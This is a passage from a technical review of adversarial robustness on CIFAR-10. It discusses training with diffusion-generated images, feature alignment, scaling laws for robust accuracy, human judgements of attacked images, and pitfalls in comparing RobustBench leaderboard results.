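Gowal and colleagues worked out conditions under which training on generated images is as good as training on real ones. For a network of limited capacity, it is sufficient that the labelling classifier is right about every realistic image and that the generator reproduces the real distribution exactly. A network with unlimited capacity needs less from the generator, which has to meet only two requirements:

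- It can produce pictures arbitrarily close to every realistic image.
- It never produces a picture that lies within the attack limit of a realistic image but gets a different label.

A large network can fit unrealistic images without changing its predictions near realistic ones, so blurry generated samples do no harm. In a smaller network, these samples take up capacity that could be used to fit realistic images.

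No real generator or classifier fully meets these conditions, so Gowal and colleagues tested what happens when the conditions are not met. With labels from a network that was only 74.47% accurate, DDPM images still raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 to 58.15%, about 2.6 points less than with the usual labels. To test the effect of model capacity, they treated BigGAN images as the "real" images and trained on a mixture of 99% Gaussian samples and 1% BigGAN images. On this mixture, a WRN-70-16 was 17.4 points more robust than a ResNet-18. The advantage of size is harder to see with good images, since one million DDPM images helped the WRN-28-10 and the WRN-70-16 by almost the same amount.

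Whether poor generated images help or harm often depends on the ratio in which they are mixed with real ones. Gaussian samples raised robust accuracy when CIFAR-10 images made up 50% to 90% of each batch, and lowered it when the CIFAR-10 share was below 50%. Every generator that Gowal and colleagues tried helped at its best ratio.

Different mixing ratios may explain the conflicting results for StyleGAN images. Sehwag and colleagues report that adding 10 million of them slightly reduced robust accuracy, from 53.1% to 52.5%, whereas Gowal and colleagues found a gain of 3.7 points with one million. Gowal and colleagues tuned the mixing ratio for each generator. Sehwag and colleagues used the weight of 0.4 that had worked best for DDPM images, which may have given the StyleGAN images too much influence. The two groups also used different versions of the generator and different training settings.

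### Learning from the diffusion model's internal features

If a diffusion model has learned something useful about pictures, its samples are only one way to pass that on. Huang and colleagues used its internal features as well. During adversarial training, they give the classifier an attacked image and give a frozen diffusion model a slightly noisy copy of the original, along with its class. A small additional network translates the classifier's features into the form used by the diffusion model. Training then minimises

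adversarial loss − λ · similarity(translated classifier features, diffusion features)

where the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of features and λ is 1.2. The classifier thus learns to represent an attacked image much as the diffusion model represents the original. The diffusion model plays no part in classifying new images, so the finished classifier runs as fast as before.

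They chose these features because they seemed varied and already somewhat robust. A linear classifier trained on the frozen features withstood small attacks better than an ordinary network, but it was much less robust than an adversarially trained one at 8/255.

For CIFAR-10, the diffusion model was the same EDM that generated the additional images. The comparison includes WideResNets and ViT-B/2, a transformer that divides each image into 2×2-pixel patches.

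| Generated images | Network | Epochs | Without alignment | With alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | WRN-34-10 | 200 | 55.27% | 57.71% |
| 1 million | WRN-28-10 | 400 | 63.35% | 64.09% |
| 20 million | WRN-28-10 | 2,400 | 67.31% | 67.86% |
| 20 million | ViT-B/2 | 500 | 66.41% | 67.68% |
| 50 million | ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 71.31% | 72.03% |

Alignment improved robust accuracy in every row, by 0.6 to 2.4 points. It also raised clean accuracy, from 84.62% to 89.18% without generated images and from 94.35% to 95.13% with 50 million. The networks also became more robust to ℓ2 attacks, although training used only ℓ∞ attacks. Gains were similar on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The advantage over the best competing method was sometimes tiny. With 20 million images, a modified version of the TRADES divergence reached 67.75% robust accuracy on the same WRN-28-10, 0.11 points lower than alignment, and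 its clean accuracy was a point lower.

Comparing the rows doesn't isolate how much robustness the generated images add, because the network and the length of training also change. The earlier experiments by Wang and colleagues help separate these effects. For a WRN-28-10 trained for 400 epochs, going from no generated images to 50 million added about ten points. Longer training added roughly another three, and a larger network three or four more.

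Huang and colleagues also tested whether noise alone made the diffusion features useful. They trained the same kind of encoder to classify noisy images and aligned the WRN-28-10 with this encoder instead. With one million generated images, robust accuracy was 62.62%, lower than without alignment. The useful features therefore seem to come from learning to generate images.

Generated images and alignment appear to affect a classifier differently. Huang and colleagues counted how many principal components of its features (the directions in which the features vary most) were needed to keep 99% of its clean accuracy. The count was 14 for plain adversarial training, 11 for training with generated images, and 42 for alignment without generated images. On ImageNet, both generated images and alignment made the features easier to break down into a few simple parts, a property some researchers associate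 with robustness.

### Is image quality the main cause?

Huang and colleagues suggest that the smaller number of components may reflect how easy the generated images are to classify, and that the images' quality may not be the main reason they help.

The ablations support part of this view. EDM images from five denoising steps have a poor FID of 35.54, yet they raised robust accuracy by more than three points over training without generated images. Ten steps added another five points, so quality matters when the images are bad. Once FID is below about 3, improving it further adds a point or less, which is similar to the gain from class conditioning and smaller than the gain from training for longer on many images.

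Alignment adds 2.4 points without generated images, but less than one point when a WideResNet already trains on them. The networks in the two cases aren't identical, but the smaller gain is some indirect evidence that the images already pass on part of what the diffusion model has learned. FID measures how closely generated images resemble real ones overall. Its failure to rank DDPM above StyleGAN suggests that it may miss whatever makes the images useful for robustness. A direct test of the easy-image explanation would vary the difficulty of the images while keeping their FID, labels and number the same.

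## How robust accuracy grows with data, model size and computing

Most experiments with generated images changed several things at once, such as the number of images, network size and training length. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) systematically varied model size, number of images and image quality over 238 training runs. They fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from model size and amount of data. Developers of language models use such formulas to choose a model size for a given budget. Bartoldson and colleagues also used theirs to estimate the upper limit of robust accuracy.

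### The training runs

The experiments used eight WideResNets, from WRN-28-4 with 6 million parameters to WRN-82-16 with 316 million. The training images came from EDM with 5, 6, 7, 10 or 20 denoising steps and from two newer generators, PFGM++ and discriminator guidance (DG). FID ranged from 35.54 for five-step EDM images to 1.65 for DG images. Each network trained on 5 million to 100 million images from a single source, without any CIFAR-10 images.

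In nearly all cases the network was trained on each image only once, as language models usually are on their training text. The number of images and the length of training therefore increased together, so the fit can't separate their effects.

Running AutoAttack on every network would have taken a lot of computing, so Bartoldson and colleagues tested them with a 40-step PGD attack on the margin. Accuracy under this attack tends to be about one percentage point higher than under AutoAttack.

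### The formula

Let N be the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The formula predicts the TRADES loss on attacked test images:

L = A / N^α + B · (1 + FID)^ζ / D^β + E · (1 + FID)^ε

The symbols β and ε are fitted exponents here, unrelated to the TRADES weight and the attack limit. With the fitted values, the formula becomes

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 · (1 + FID)^−0.28 / D^0.23 + 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16.

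The first term is the loss due to the network's limited size, and doubling the number of parameters reduces it by about 15%. The second term is the loss due to the limited number of images, and doubling the number of images also reduces it by about 15%. The third term is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited images.

Image quality affects two terms of the formula. A higher FID increases the third term, so poor images lower the maximum robust accuracy. It also shrinks the second term, so adding more poor images helps less.

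A straight line converts the predicted loss into robust accuracy:

robust accuracy = 125.75% − 74.96% · L

For the network with 316 million parameters, the two formulas give these accuracies under the 40-step attack:

| FID | 5 million images | 100 million images | Unlimited images | Unlimited images and parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.79 | 59% | 65% | 71% | 76% |
| 1.65 | 63% | 71% | 79% | 84% |
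| 0 | 64% | 74% | 85% | 90% |

Increasing the number of images from 5 million to 100 million adds about 6 points to robust accuracy at an FID of 6.79, 8 at 1.65 and more than 10 at zero, so better images help more when there are many of them.

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted most of the constants to runs on DG images and the two quality exponents to runs on three of the EDM sources. The formula then accurately predicted the loss on two held-out sources, PFGM++ and six-step EDM. The formula fitted poorly when they included the worst images, which had an FID of 35.54. They also left out small networks trained on more than 10 million good images, which tended to underfit, but including those runs hardly changed the constants.

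### How to divide a computing budget

Adversarial training of a WideResNet takes about 7,822 · N · D arithmetic operations, compared with the usual estimate of 6 · N · D for a language model. Part of the difference comes from the attack. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes as much computing as 27 forward passes, while an ordinary step takes 3. A WideResNet also applies each parameter at many positions in the image, which further multiplies the number of operations.

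The formula gives the lowest loss at each computing budget when the number of parameters grows as the budget to the power 0.48 and the number of images as the budget to the power 0.52. With ten times the computing, the best choice is therefore a network about 3 times as large, trained on about 3.3 times as many images.

These exponents don't change with image quality, because the formula uses the same α and β for all images. Bartoldson and colleagues also used a simpler method that lets the exponents vary. For each image source, they found the run with the lowest loss at each computing budget and fitted a trend to those runs. The trends suggest that a larger share of the computing should go to data when the images are better. For PFGM++ images, the best use of ten times the computing was a network 3.6 times as large and 2.7 times as many images, compared with a network 5.4 times as large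 and only 1.9 times as many images for the lower-quality five-step EDM images.

Bartoldson and colleagues found by every method they tried that the WRN-70-16 of Wang and colleagues was too large for its computing budget and had trained on too few images. To test this, they used the same budget to train a WRN-82-8, which has 79 million parameters to the larger network's 267 million. It reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, 0.9 points more than the WRN-70-16. A smaller network also takes less computing to use once trained, and by the formula's estimate, a network half the best size needs only about 10% more computing in training.

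### The 73.71% network

For their best result, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WRN-94-16 with 366 million parameters. They generated 100 million images with each of their three best sources and mixed in one CIFAR-10 image for every seven generated ones. Training ran through 500 million images, counting repeats, so it used each generated image about 1.5 times and each CIFAR-10 image about 1,250 times. The network reached 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% clean accuracy.

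This run took nearly six times as much computing as the largest run used to fit the formula, so it is a modest test of how well the formula extrapolates. For an FID of 1.65, the formula gives about 73.6% accuracy under the 40-step attack, which would be slightly less than 73% under AutoAttack. The network did about one percentage point better, perhaps because it also trained on real images.

Training directly on real images wasn't essential, however. Another network reached 71.7% robust accuracy after training on 300 million generated images and no CIFAR-10 images, though the generators were trained on CIFAR-10.

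### The predicted plateau

The 90% in the bottom right corner of the table is the plateau that Bartoldson and colleagues predict for unlimited computing and perfect images. With images as good as their best source, predicted accuracy levels off at about 84%. They estimate that even with unlimited perfect images, matching human performance would take around 10^30 operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of 2024's leading graphics processors. With that much computing, the fitted constants imply a network of roughly 3 trillion parameters trained on 45 trillion images, with a robust accuracy of about 89%.

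These numbers are extrapolations, since the budget of 10^30 operations is about four billion times that of the largest training run used in the fit. No network in the study came near the plateau, so its estimated height depends on the curve that Bartoldson and colleagues chose. They also fitted a more complicated formula in which poor images limit the benefit of more data. That formula gives a plateau of about 87% for perfect images.

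A simpler trend fitted to the best runs has no plateau. For PFGM++ images and 10^25 operations, it predicts a loss of 0.50, or 88% accuracy, while the main formula predicts 0.61, or 80%. The two methods broadly agree on how to allocate a computing budget close to those tested, but their accuracy predictions differ by eight points long before 10^30 operations.

Predicting robust accuracy for perfect images, with an FID of 0, also extrapolates beyond the data, because the lowest FID in the study was 1.65. In earlier experiments, FID failed to rank StyleGAN2 and DDPM images by their usefulness for training. It may work better within this study, where all the images came from diffusion models or closely related models. The formula is good evidence that more computing brings slow, shrinking gains with these methods, but weak evidence that robust accuracy has a limit at 90%.

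### What people see in the attacked images

A plateau below 100% could come from a flaw in the formula or from attacked images that no longer match their labels. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team classified the attacked versions and rated their confidence in each answer as low or high. They then classified the originals. GPT-4, a language model that can process images, also classified the attacked versions.

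On average, the three people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and their accuracy was 25% lower than on the originals. If they had also classified attacked versions of the other 7,371 test images and got every one right, their average accuracy on the whole test set would have been 90.46%. The estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their label is based on this figure.

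That estimate is probably too high, because people also misclassify some images that haven't been attacked. The reported drop implies that the participants got roughly 300 to 400 of the originals wrong on average, compared with 954 of the attacked versions. The network had also misclassified 632 of the originals, so the collection contained many images that were hard even without an attack.

Bartoldson and colleagues also counted the spoiled images more directly. They treated an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four participants gave the original label, or if one participant gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or 7.3% of the test set. Of these, 39% seemed to show a different class, and most participants made the same mistake as the network. One attacked horse, for example, looked like a dog. The rest did not clearly show anything.

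Attacks on ordinary networks often exploit patterns that people don't notice. A robust network ignores most of those patterns, so an attacker has to change features that the network still relies on. Bartoldson and colleagues saw attacks of at most eight colour steps alter edges, textures and colours in the important parts of a picture, which are features that people use too. They cite earlier experiments in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones.

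### What 100% robust accuracy would mean

Robust accuracy assumes that the correct label stays the same under every allowed change to an image. If an attack can make a horse look like a dog, a network with 100% robust accuracy would still have to answer "horse". This is possible in principle, as long as no altered picture lies within the allowed distance of two test images with different labels. But the network would then disagree with people about what the altered picture shows, which is not the purpose of making it robust. A more sensible target is therefore somewhat below 100%.

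The same problem can affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that, after an ordinary ten-step training attack, looks like something between a horse and a dog, but adversarial training still labels it a horse. They didn't measure how often this happens or whether removing such images would help.

They propose removing invalid images from the test instead, which changes the scores as follows:

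| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person (estimated upper bound) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The network scores about 17 points below people in both columns. Invalid images lower the target, but they don't explain this gap. The new test would also be hard to standardise, because an attack on a different network may make different images invalid.

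Three participants are too few for a precise estimate, especially since all three were on the team running the study. The count of 727 also depends on the number of participants, because with more people, more images would get a confident correct answer from someone and count as valid. The study does establish that a substantial number of images are invalid. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that their human estimate of 90.46% is close to the formula's plateau, but both figures are too uncertain for this agreement to mean much.

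### The highest scores so far

The 73.71% network was still first on RobustBench in April 2026, and the leaderboard had no CIFAR-10 entries newer than 2024. Bunzel (2026) compared the leaderboard's robust networks with ordinary classifiers in *VanillaBench* and also found no robust networks published after 2024. Bunzel names a MeanSparse network as the most robust, but relies on its AutoAttack score, which overstates that network's robustness. The ten networks with the highest AutoAttack scores had an average clean accuracy of 93.65%, 5.85 points below that of the best ordinary classifier.

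A higher score exists outside the leaderboard. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, reached 74.97% under AutoAttack with ViT-L/2, a larger Vision Transformer than ViT-B/2 (one of their tables gives 74.94%). They used the same 50 million EDM images as Wang and colleagues, whose WideResNet is in the first row:

| Network | Parameters | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
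|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Training for longer raised the score of ViT-L/2 by 2.8 points without any new images. The longest run used each generated image about eight times and covered 500 million images counting repeats. That is as many as the WRN-94-16 of Bartoldson and colleagues, but with a sixth as many different generated images. Reusing images evidently still helps at this scale, at least for transformers. At the speed Wu and colleagues report, the run took about 43 hours on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips.

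They also changed the optimiser and some training settings, so the type of network isn't the only difference. The new optimiser made almost no difference to a WRN-28-10, which scored 67.42% with it and 67.31% without it. The TRADES weight β also made little difference, since ViT-B/2 scored between 70.69% and 71.31% for values from 2 to 6. Transformers therefore probably have a real advantage here. The constants in Bartoldson and colleagues' formula describe WideResNets, so a better type of network could reach the same accuracy with less computing than the formula predicts.

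Vision Transformers had done poorly on CIFAR-10, which Wu and colleagues attribute to a lack of data. They trained ViT-B/2 for 1,000 epochs with different mixtures of real and generated images. It reached 56.85% under a 40-step PGD attack when trained on CIFAR-10 alone, and 73.77% with 90% generated images. Some of this 17-point gain comes from preventing robust overfitting, because they always kept the final network instead of stopping early. With generated images alone it reached 73.56%, so the real images added very little.

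The best score of Huang and colleagues in 2026, 72.03% with ViT-B/2, remains below that of the larger transformer.

### Does more data help elsewhere?

Generated images also help on ImageNet, which already has over a million training images. Huang and colleagues added 4 million generated images when adversarially training two networks that had already learned general visual features. At ε = 4/255, robust accuracy rose from 49.40% to 54.34% for ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, and from 51.62% to 54.88% for a Vision Transformer.

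*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) studies the effect of sample size in a simplified two-layer transformer, then tests the predictions on a full-sized one. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a larger training set reduced both clean and robust error. These tests used a different attack limit from the usual 8/255, so the results support the direction of the effect but don't establish its size on the standard benchmark.

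More training data seems to improve robustness much less without adversarial training. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 existing image classifiers trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Their attacks didn't use the networks' gradients and had no limit on how much they could change an image. The attacks included colour changes, geometric masks laid over the image, pasted objects and artistic renderings.

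Classifiers trained on ten times as much data were fooled 3.2 percentage points less often on average, but they also tended to be larger. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, ten times the data reduced the success rate of attacks by only 0.46 points, while ten times the parameters reduced it by 12.5 points. The models also differed in design and training method, so these comparisons don't show how more data would affect a given model.

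The choice of images seemed to matter more than their number. DINOv2-G, trained on carefully selected images, had the lowest average attack success rate, at 10.3%. Two SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many images came close but didn't beat it. This fits the CIFAR-10 experiments in which better-selected web images raised robust accuracy and random ones hardly helped.

Zimmerli and colleagues also asked six people to classify pictures covered by one of the geometric masks. The masks were easy to see, yet the people's average accuracy stayed above 93% even at the strongest setting, where the best models tested were about 87% accurate. The size of a change is a poor measure of whether the label still fits, because a large visible change can leave a picture recognisable, while a change of at most eight colour steps can make another one misleading.

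*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) examines adversarially trained Pythia models, a family of language models of different sizes trained on the same amount of text. It cites earlier evidence that larger models need fewer adversarial examples to become robust, although each round of training takes more computing. When the attack used in training was too weak, no Pythia model of any size brought the success rate of a stronger attack below the 10% target.

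## Why reported gains are hard to compare across papers

RobustBench's extra-data flag covers real images from outside CIFAR-10 but not generated images. The 2019 network from Carmon and colleagues is therefore flagged for using 500,000 web images, while the network at the top of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard is not flagged, although it trained on 300 million generated images.

### The extra-data flag

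Because of the rule, someone looking down the leaderboard for the best result without extra data first finds 19 networks that were trained on 1 million to 300 million generated images but are not marked as using extra data. The first network trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images comes after them, at 58.09%. The number of generated images appears in a note under each paper's title, not in a column.

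The argument for the rule is that generated images add no outside information. The generative models learned from the same 50,000 images as the classifier, so anyone who has CIFAR-10 can make such images without collecting more photographs. Ordinary training also creates new images. It usually adds a four-pixel border to each image, crops a random 32-by-32 square and flips half of the results. With 81 possible crop positions and two orientations, each image has 162 versions, for a total of 8.1 million across the training set. Nobody calls these additional data, and a generative model is arguably a more elaborate way of doing the same thing.

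Croce and colleagues flag extra data because it gives "a clear advantage for both clean and robust accuracy". The argument against exempting generated images from the flag is that they now give this advantage too. The exemption mattered less when the paper was published. The best network trained on generated images was then third on the leaderboard with 64.58%, two points behind the leader, which had used web images.

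Computing budgets have also become very unequal. Carmon and colleagues trained their network in 28 hours on four graphics cards, or 112 GPU-hours. Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-70-16, which is seven times as large, on 50 million generated images. Generating the images and training the network together take roughly 3,100 GPU-hours.

Both arguments are reasonable, because one concerns information and the other concerns resources. A single yes-or-no column can't record both.

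### Ensembles and borrowed networks

Outside images can also influence a classifier through another network trained on them. Two leaderboard entries combine a WRN-70-16 trained on 50 million generated images with a ResNet-152 pre-trained on outside photographs. This raises clean accuracy to about 95.2%, roughly two points above the WRN-70-16 of Wang and colleagues. RobustBench marks both ensembles, which is consistent with its rule.

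The leaderboard applies its flag for outside images inconsistently to MeanSparse, which adds an operation to a trained network. The two networks it builds on are unflagged because they used only generated images. The versions with MeanSparse are flagged, although the leaderboard's notes mention no outside images for them. This may be a mistake, but anyone who excludes flagged entries will keep the original networks and lose the modified ones.

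A harder case comes from Huang and colleagues, who train a classifier to imitate the internal features of a diffusion model. They usually use a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, but in one test they used Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general image generator trained on web pictures. With one million generated images, robust accuracy was 63.35% without imitation, 63.60% with Stable Diffusion and 64.09% with the CIFAR-10 model. The classifier in the Stable Diffusion test imitated features learned from outside pictures, although it never trained on those pictures itself. If the flag marks the use of outside information, this classifier should be flagged, even though imitating Stable Diffusion gave no advantage over imitating the CIFAR-10 model.

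### Comparisons that change only the data

The most useful comparisons come from groups that trained the same network with and without additional images. The training settings for the two runs rarely match exactly, and an exact match might not be fair. For a WRN-28-10, Gowal and colleagues found that the best training length was twice as long with web images as without them, so training both networks for the same length would have put one at a disadvantage.

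The table lists several such comparisons. Each row uses one architecture and one group's results, and the additional data is always 500,000 web images.

| Comparison | Network | Without | With | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues, own early-stopped baseline | WRN-28-10 | 54.1% | 62.5% | 8.4 |
| Gowal and colleagues, best length for each | WRN-28-10 | 50.80% | 58.41% | 7.6 |
| Gowal and colleagues, final networks | WRN-70-16 | 57.14% | 65.87% | 8.7 |
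| Rebuffi and colleagues, standard crops | WRN-28-10 | 54.44% | 63.05% | 8.6 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, CutMix | WRN-28-10 | 57.50% | 62.06% | 4.6 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, CutMix | WRN-70-16 | 60.07% | 66.56% | 6.5 |

Every row without CutMix shows a gain of about eight points, even though the first row comes from a tuned PGD attack and the others from stronger tests. The gain is smaller with CutMix, mainly because CutMix improves the network trained on CIFAR-10 alone. If the networks trained with and without web images each use whichever of the two augmentations works better for them, the images add 5.6 points for the WRN-28-10 and 6.5 for the WRN-70-16. A paper can therefore report a gain of five points or nearly nine from the same images, depending on how much effort went into the baseline.

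The kind of additional data also matters in Rebuffi and colleagues' results. With CutMix, their WRN-70-16 did 2.4 points better using 500,000 web images than using one million generated ones. Without CutMix, the web images were ahead by 2.3 points on both the WRN-28-10 and the WRN-70-16, so the advantage doesn't seem to depend much on the network or the augmentation. It may be smaller for small networks. Helper-based adversarial training, a 2021 method, has two PreAct ResNet-18 entries on RobustBench, at 57.67% with web images and 57.09% with a million generated images.

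All these generated images came from DDPM, the older kind of diffusion model, so the comparison doesn't show that photographs are better than the images researchers generate now.

### Comparisons that change only the method

It is also possible to hold the data roughly constant and ask how much the training method matters. The WRN-28-10 entries marked for extra data include these:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
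|---|---|---|
| More weight on misclassified images (MART) | 87.50% | 56.29% |
| Removal of most connections (HYDRA) | 88.98% | 57.14% |
| Robust self-training (Carmon and colleagues) | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Weights based on distance to the decision boundary | 89.36% | 59.64% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 88.25% | 60.04% |

The range is 3.75 points, less than half of the typical gain from adding web images. It probably overstates the differences between algorithms, because HYDRA is designed to produce a compressed network, with some loss of robustness. The flag also doesn't show which images a group used or how it mixed them with CIFAR-10. Croce and colleagues say only that the extra data is often the file from Carmon and colleagues.

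The last row is the best-controlled comparison, because Wu and colleagues applied their weight perturbation method directly to robust self-training, which added half a point. Another WRN-28-10, from Gowal and colleagues, reaches 62.76%, but both its web images and its training method differ.

Three methods from 2021 and 2022, each using a WRN-28-10 and one million generated images, have robust accuracies of 60.73%, 60.97% and 61.04%. Wang and colleagues later reached 63.96% with the same network and number of images but a better diffusion model. Changing the generator made about ten times as much difference as the range among the three earlier methods.

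### Two gains from 2019

The first two papers on web images both announced large improvements over TRADES. Uesato and colleagues reported 56.30% under the MultiTargeted attack, 3.72 points more than the published TRADES network. Their best network had 106 layers, though, and the TRADES network had 34. The paper's results for shallower networks split the improvement into steps:

| Network | Web images | Robust accuracy | Change |
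|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, 34 layers | None | 52.58% | |
| Uesato and colleagues, 34 layers | 200,000 | 53.35% | +0.77 |
| Uesato and colleagues, 70 layers | 200,000 | 55.04% | +1.69 |
| Uesato and colleagues, 106 layers | 200,000 | 56.30% | +1.26 |

At equal depth, the web images and the new loss together added only 0.77 points. The remaining 2.95 points may not come from depth alone. The deeper networks may have helped because there were more images to fit, and the paper reports no 106-layer network trained without web images. The 34-layer network from Uesato and colleagues is also narrower than the 34-layer TRADES network, with a width factor of 8 instead of 10 and about 30 million parameters instead of about 46 million. With networks of equal size, the gain from the images and the loss would probably be larger than 0.77 points.

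In the same paper, Uesato and colleagues retrained the plain adversarial training baseline, and its accuracy under MultiTargeted rose from 44.54% to 47.10%. They attribute the increase mainly to a much shorter training schedule, which they say adds about three points. The increase is several times the gain at equal depth, and it involved no additional images.

Uesato and colleagues released a 106-layer network, but RobustBench lists it as a WRN-28-10. The only WRN-28-10 that Uesato and colleagues describe is the ordinary classifier that selected the web images, so the label is probably a clerical error. The released network has about 104 million parameters, nearly three times as many as a WRN-28-10. A reader who trusts the label would conclude that Carmon and colleagues' network scored 3.5 points higher at equal size, when it was actually much smaller.

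For Carmon and colleagues, the size of the gain depends on the baseline. Their network scored 62.5% under tuned PGD, which can be set against three different TRADES results:

| TRADES baseline | Robust accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Published WRN-34-10 | 55.4% | 7.1 |
| Own WRN-28-10, Zhang and colleagues' settings, stopped early | 54.1% | 8.4 |
| Own WRN-28-10, own settings, end of training | 50.8% | 11.7 |

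The paper's headline uses the smallest of these gains. The second is the best estimate of what the images add, because the networks are the same size and early stopping has removed most of the harm from robust overfitting. The third keeps the training settings constant, but those settings fail on 50,000 images, so it combines the benefit of the web images with the damage from overfitting that early stopping alone could have avoided.

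### Smaller differences that add up

Many papers report improvements of a point or less, and several routine choices have effects of that size.

| Difference between two results | Approximate effect on robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attack limit of 0.031 instead of 8/255 | 0.4 points |
| 800 epochs instead of 400, with 1 million generated images | 0.6 points |
| SiLU activation function instead of ReLU, with web images | 1.1 points |
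| Checkpoint chosen on the test set | 0.2 points |
| Another training run | 0.03 to 0.25 points |
| Another random seed for AutoAttack | 0.02 points |

Seven leaderboard entries use a perturbation limit of 0.031, which is 7.9 colour steps instead of 8. Huang and colleagues list a WRN-34-10 whose robust accuracy falls from 78.58% at two colour steps to 55.27% at eight, or 3.9 points per step. If the decline is roughly even, reducing the limit by a tenth of a step raises robust accuracy by nearly 0.4 points. On RobustBench, the method that weights images by their distance to the decision boundary uses the smaller limit and leads Carmon and colleagues by 0.11 points, so the difference in limits could account for more than three times that lead.

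Differences in training length are easy to overlook because "epoch" has more than one meaning. Wang and colleagues count every 50,000 images as one epoch, so 100 epochs are always 5 million training examples. If an epoch is one pass through all the images, 100 epochs on 50,000 real and 200,000 generated images are 25 million. The two 2019 papers differed even more. Carmon and colleagues trained for about 10 million examples and Uesato and colleagues for over 100 million.

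Variation between runs is small for large, carefully trained networks. Carmon and colleagues trained their network three times, and the best and worst results were about 0.2 points apart. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack on one WRN-28-10 with four random seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.016 points, equivalent to fewer than two test images. Randomness in the attack can therefore be ignored in almost any comparison, but randomness in training matters when the claimed gain is only a few tenths of a point.

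### Sampling error on 10,000 images

Even a perfectly measured score depends on which 10,000 images happen to be in the test set. If a network's true robust accuracy on images of this kind is p, and the test has n images, then the standard error of the score is

√( p · (1 − p) / n ).

An accuracy of 70% measured on 10,000 test images has a standard error of about 0.46 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 0.9 points in each direction.

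Differences of less than a point between networks on the leaderboard can be meaningful, because all the networks are tested on the same images. If the test set happens to contain many hard images, both scores fall together and the difference changes much less. If each network had its own set of test images, the standard error of the difference would be 0.65 points, and differences of less than a point would mean almost nothing.

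Only the images on which two networks disagree affect the comparison. Let b be the number of images on which only the first network withstands the attack, and c the number on which only the second does. The difference in robust accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is approximately

√(b + c) / n.

Suppose one network scores 70.5% and another 70.0%, a difference of 50 images. The strength of the evidence depends on how often they disagree:

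| Images on which they disagree | Standard error of the difference | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.20 points | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 points | 1.6 |
| 2,000 | 0.45 points | 1.1 |
| 4,180 (failures unrelated) | 0.65 points | 0.8 |

Robust networks probably disagree much less than assumed in the last row. Croce and colleagues found that adversarial examples made for one robust network often fool another, which suggests that the networks share many weaknesses. How convincing a half-point lead is depends on how much the two networks disagree, and readers can't work that out from the two totals alone.

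Very small leads can be judged from the totals alone. A lead of 0.11 points is 11 of the 10,000 test images. It would exceed the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors only if the two networks disagreed on no more than about 31 images, which is hardly plausible for networks that different groups trained separately.

When two networks have similar reported robust accuracy, readers can often compare them directly, because RobustBench offers many of its networks for download. They can attack both networks and count the test images on which only one withstands the attack. The result applies only to those two trained networks, so a claim that one training method is better than another also has to allow for variation between training runs.

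### A gain in ℓ∞ may not be a gain in ℓ2

Most CIFAR-10 papers train and test under the same ℓ∞ limit. Huang and colleagues also tested their networks and several earlier ones under an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, although all of these networks were trained only against ℓ∞ attacks.

| Network | Generated images | Epochs | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 400 | 63.35% | 66.70% |
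| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 800 | 63.96% | 66.72% |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 2,400 | 67.31% | 70.25% |
| WRN-28-10, modified TRADES divergence | 20 million | 2,400 | 67.75% | 69.61% |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 2,000 | 70.69% | 69.78% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 2,000 | 71.07% | 68.71% |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 2,000 | 71.31% | 72.00% |

Going from one million to 20 million images and training longer improved both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 accuracy. Moving from the WRN-28-10 with 20 million images to the WRN-70-16 with 50 million raised ℓ∞ accuracy by 3.4 points but lowered ℓ2 accuracy by half a point. Doubling training from 400 to 800 epochs improved only ℓ∞ accuracy. The modified divergence and the RaWideResNet, a redesigned WideResNet, each raised ℓ∞ accuracy by about 0.4 points but lowered ℓ2 accuracy by more than that.

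Additional data can also help against ℓ2 attacks. In a small experiment under an ℓ2 limit of 0.87, Uesato and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 32.7% with 4,000 labelled images to 55.2% by adding 32,000 unlabelled ones. Networks designed for an ℓ2 limit also score much higher. Croce and colleagues measured 78.80% for one WRN-28-10 at ε = 0.5. A higher ℓ∞ score shows better defence against ℓ∞ attacks, but a claim of greater general robustness needs at least one test under a different limit.

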